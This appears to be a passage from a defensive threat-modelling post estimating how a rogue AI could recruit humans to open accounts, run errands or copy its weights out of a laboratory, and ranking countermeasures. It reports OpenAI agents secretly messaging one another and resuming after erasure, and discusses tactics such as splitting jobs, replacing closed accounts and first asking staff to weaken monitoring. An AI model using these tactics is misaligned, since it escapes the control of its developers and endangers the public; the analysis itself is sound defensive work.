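Real attempts are not independent. If an AI submits the same forged passport to the same software 100 times, it may fail every time or succeed every time. Layers of defence can also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The paper is about aligning AI models, but the arithmetic applies to any layered defence. For example, one person who lends an AI genuine identity documents can get it past the checks at a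 hiring site, a bank and a card company.

Alarms can also fail together. Suppose a reporting system is equally likely to work well (*a* = 0.5) or not at all (*a* = 0), perhaps because nobody reads the mailbox. If *a* were always 0.25, the average of the two, an AI that needed five helpers would have about a 0.003 chance of succeeding. With the unreliable system, its chance is about 0.5. Defenders should therefore make sure that reports reach someone before they try to get more of them.

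The formula also leaves out reports by people who have already agreed to help. If each recruited helper has a chance *r* of exposing the operation in time, the AI's chance of keeping five helpers becomes (*P*(1 − *r*))<sup>5</sup>. With *a* at 0.05 and *r* at 0.2, that chance falls from 0.16 to about 0.05. *r* is probably higher for long tasks, because a helper who hosts a computer for a year has far more time to change their mind than one who carries a box across town.

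The most doubtful assumption is that an alarm ends the operation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test were leaving one another messages in a system for distributing software. The traffic caused an outage on 4 July, and two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that newly launched agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. About 1,200 agents used the main new message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that after OpenAI removed the agents' ability to post messages, they wrote messages in directory names instead.

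These agents did not recruit people, and they ran on OpenAI's own computers, where the company could stop them. Even so, the first alarm did not prevent the second operation. The agent that founded the main board worked out for itself how to post messages, so erasing the old messages had not removed the opportunity to post. Wijk and colleagues also report that this agent passed its notes to another agent that had more of its computing budget left.

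It therefore helps to treat *a* as the chance that someone reports a failed approach multiplied by the chance that the report stops every copy of the AI. If people report half of all failed approaches but only one report in 10 stops every copy, *a* is 0.05. If 10 copies recruit separately, each with an 18% chance of success, and a report stops only the copy that prompted it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%.

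Defenders can replace some of these guesses with tests. A hiring site could pay people to pose as clients, post harmless jobs that look suspicious, and count how many get through, how many workers report them and how quickly staff act. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, tested banks in a similar way. They set up shell companies, which do no real business, and emailed thousands of requests for accounts to banks around the world. The banks treated companies that seemed to carry a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing almost the same as companies that seemed harmless. A bank that replied to an email might still have refused to open an account later. Still, the result is reason to doubt that banks would look much harder at a suspicious company run by an AI than at an ordinary one.

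### Where an AI goes when one route closes

An AI that can choose will use the easiest route still open. If it can get a usable account by three routes, at a cost of $100, $120 or $1,000 in money and effort, closing the $100 route raises its cost by only $20. Closing the $120 route as well adds another $880. The second measure looks far better, but alone it would have achieved nothing, because the AI would have kept using the $100 route. Evaluating a measure fairly therefore requires working out what the AI would do next.

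Research on crime suggests that such substitution is common but far from certain. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of practical crime-prevention projects and found signs that crime had moved elsewhere in 26% of 574 observations. A later review, CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, found some displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it. It also found that benefits had spread to places or times the measure did not target in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for this effect. CREST cautions that many of the studies have weak designs.

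Many thieves act on an opportunity and may give up when it disappears. An AI with a fixed goal and plenty of time to plan would probably behave more like a determined attacker. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a review in which tighter airport security was associated with more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and hostage-taking. The data are old, but these attackers, like such an AI, had a goal they could pursue in other ways.

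The port of Rotterdam is a closer parallel. CREST reports that after the port improved its security, cocaine traffickers used port employees to bypass checks or supply information and access cards. This is only one study, but it is a reason for a laboratory to tighten its insider controls at the same time as its outer defences.

### Routes against measures

The forum post *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* lists techniques that a rogue agent might use, with a defence against each. One technique is hiring people to get past KYC checks, and the proposed defence is for task platforms to verify their users' identities. By design, the post does not specify what access the agent starts with. That access matters a great deal for recruitment, so the table below treats the three sponsor situations separately.

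In the table, "strong" means that the measure forces the AI to recruit an extra person or abandon the route. "Partial" means that it slows the AI, raises its costs or leaves evidence. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. A laboratory whose own model misbehaves counts as an unaware sponsor.

| Route | Measure | No sponsor | Unaware sponsor | Willing sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid tasks | identity and payment checks on clients | strong: the AI has no verified name | none: the sponsor is a genuine customer | partial: the sponsor passes, but investigators get a name |
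| Paid tasks | spending limits and owner approval | none: there is no owner | strong: the owner can refuse | none: the owner agrees |
| Paid tasks | review of what a job asks for | partial: the AI can split the job | partial: the AI can split the job | partial: the AI can split the job |
| Paid tasks | workers' reports | partial: the AI may open a new account | strong: the owner can stop the agent | partial: police can question the sponsor |
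| Ordinary employment | checks on employers and remote workers | strong: someone must lend a company or a face | none: the sponsor's papers are genuine | partial: the papers lead to the sponsor |
| Persuasion | identity and payment checks | none: supporters may work unpaid | none: supporters may work unpaid | none: supporters may work unpaid |
| Persuasion | search for risky requests and fake accounts | partial: platforms see accounts but rarely private chats | partial: the provider sees chats, but requests can look harmless | partial: the sponsor can use an unmonitored model |
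| Persuasion | reports by people approached | partial: believers may stay silent | partial: believers may stay silent | partial: believers may stay silent |
| Insider | two-person approval | strong: one recruit is not enough | strong: one recruit is not enough | strong, unless the sponsor runs the laboratory |
| Insider | monitoring of messages to staff | partial: the AI can use private channels | partial: the laboratory has the records, but monitors miss things | partial: the AI can use private channels |
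| Insider | staff reports | partial: the laboratory can warn others but not stop the AI | strong: the laboratory can stop its own model | partial: police can pursue the sponsor |

An AI without a sponsor belongs in another column once someone lends it a company, and Findley and colleagues' results suggest that banks might not notice the difference.

### Fifty errands for an AI without a sponsor

If an AI needs 50 workers to do one paid errand each, finding them may be the easy part. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the median posting on RentAHuman drew 29 applications. But more than 90% of those postings allowed remote work, so a physical errand in one town would probably draw fewer.

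The AI also needs a client account. Assume each application succeeds with probability *S*, and each failed application has a 5% chance of getting the AI permanently barred. Once the AI has an account, each worker has a 5% chance of reporting the job. If the platform acts on the report, it closes the account, and the AI has to get another before continuing. The reported errand still counts as done.

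If *P* is the chance of getting an account and *c* is the chance that an errand leads to a closure, the AI completes all 50 errands with probability *P*(1 − *c*(1 − *P*))<sup>49</sup>. The exponent is 49 because a closure after the last errand comes too late to stop the AI.

| Chance that an application for an account succeeds | Platform acts on one report in five | Platform acts on four reports in five |
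|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 37% |
| 1% | 11% | 3% |

The stricter identity check has the larger effect, partly because it makes a closed account hard to replace. If any hiring site let the AI open new accounts freely, *P* would be 1 and the AI would finish its errands no matter how many accounts the sites closed. An agent that can register with an email address and pay from a self-hosted wallet is nearly in that position. One site with weak checks could therefore make the strict checks on all the others ineffective, if it had enough workers in the right places.

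Reports would achieve more if they ended the whole operation instead of closing one account. If they did, then with the weaker identity check and action on four reports in five, the AI's chance of success would fall from 37% to 9%. To end an operation, platforms would have to trace a client's other accounts and warn one another, and investigators would have to find the computers the AI runs on.

Applicants who don't get the job can report it too. If each of 50 postings drew 29 applicants, there would be 1,450 applications. If one applicant in 1,000 reported a posting, the chance of at least one report would be 77%. But the earlier base-rate example suggests that most reports about other clients would be mistaken.

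For this AI, a strict client check on every site with enough workers is the most valuable measure. Acting on reports ranks second, and comparing jobs that share an address or a source of payment ranks third. Screening the wording of postings ranks last, because a careful client can rephrase or split a request.

### One engineer for a laboratory's own model

The second AI is a model that a laboratory uses every day, and it tries to get someone to copy its weights to an outside machine. It doesn't need an account or money, so KYC checks and hiring platforms are irrelevant. We assume, as in the earlier example of a two-person rule, that it has a 2% chance of winning over each person with access. If an approach fails, that person may report it, and the laboratory then stops the model.

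The number of staff is limited, so the AI can't keep trying for ever. The table gives the AI's chance of success if it approaches each authorised person once.

| Who can copy the weights | No alarms | *a* = 0.05 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one of 50 people | 64% | 28% | 4% |
| any one of 10 people | 18% | 15% | 4% |
| two of 10 people together | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Cutting the list from 50 people to 10 helps a lot when nobody reports approaches, but hardly helps when half of the failed approaches end the operation, because the AI is then unlikely to get past the first few people. The two-person rule helps in every column.

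A model that knows its colleagues well would first approach the person it judged most likely to agree. If that engineer had a 20% chance of agreeing, the model would have at least a 20% chance of success wherever one person can act alone. No alarm could prevent success on the first approach, because there would be no earlier failure to report. If a two-person rule also required approval from a randomly chosen person with a 2% chance of agreeing, the model's chance of success on that attempt would be 0.4%.

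The laboratory's great advantage over the hiring sites is that it can switch off the AI that made the approach. The OpenAI incident suggests that it would have to stop every copy and preserve the records. It might hesitate, because stopping a model that writes most of the company's code would halt much of the work. If managers decide in advance what evidence justifies a pause, they are less likely to lose days arguing while the model approaches someone else.

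Here too, the model may substitute an easier request for a harder one. If copying weights requires two people but changing the monitoring system requires only one, the model can first ask for help changing the monitoring system.

The top-ranked measure against this AI is therefore a two-person rule that covers all of these actions and that no agent can satisfy with a borrowed login. An easy way for staff to report odd requests ranks second, together with a plan for stopping the model. Monitoring the model's messages ranks third, because it may reveal an approach that the engineer does not report. Shortening the list of people with access is also worth doing, especially where reporting is weak. Vetting ranks last because it rarely reveals who might sympathise with a model.

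### Cost, responsibility and time

Some of the most effective measures depend on many organisations acting together. The times below are rough estimates for an organisation or government that has already decided to act.

| Measure | Main cost | Who must act | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval for a few dangerous actions | staff time and slower work | one laboratory | weeks to months |
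| Staff reporting and a plan to stop a model | a small team; lost work during a pause | one laboratory | weeks |
| A report button and staff to follow it up | reviewers' wages | each hiring site | months |
| Spending limits on an agent | some approvals by hand | the agent's owner and a payment company | days to months |
| Strict client checks on every hiring site | fees, lost clients and less privacy | all sites, probably under a law | years |
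| Comparing jobs across sites | shared systems and privacy safeguards | rival companies and regulators | a year or more |

Legislation is slow even when governments agree. Most of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, for example, takes effect only three years after adoption. If an AI without a sponsor began hiring before a similar law covered client accounts, the sites could still act on reports and require a deposit from each new client.

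If only one hiring site adopts strict checks, honest clients who dislike showing a passport may leave for a competitor, and the AI can move there too. A law that covered every site would remove that disadvantage, but only in the countries where it applied. A payment company that serves many hiring sites might act sooner than lawmakers by refusing to handle payments for any site that doesn't identify its clients, though this wouldn't affect sites that accept cryptocurrency directly.
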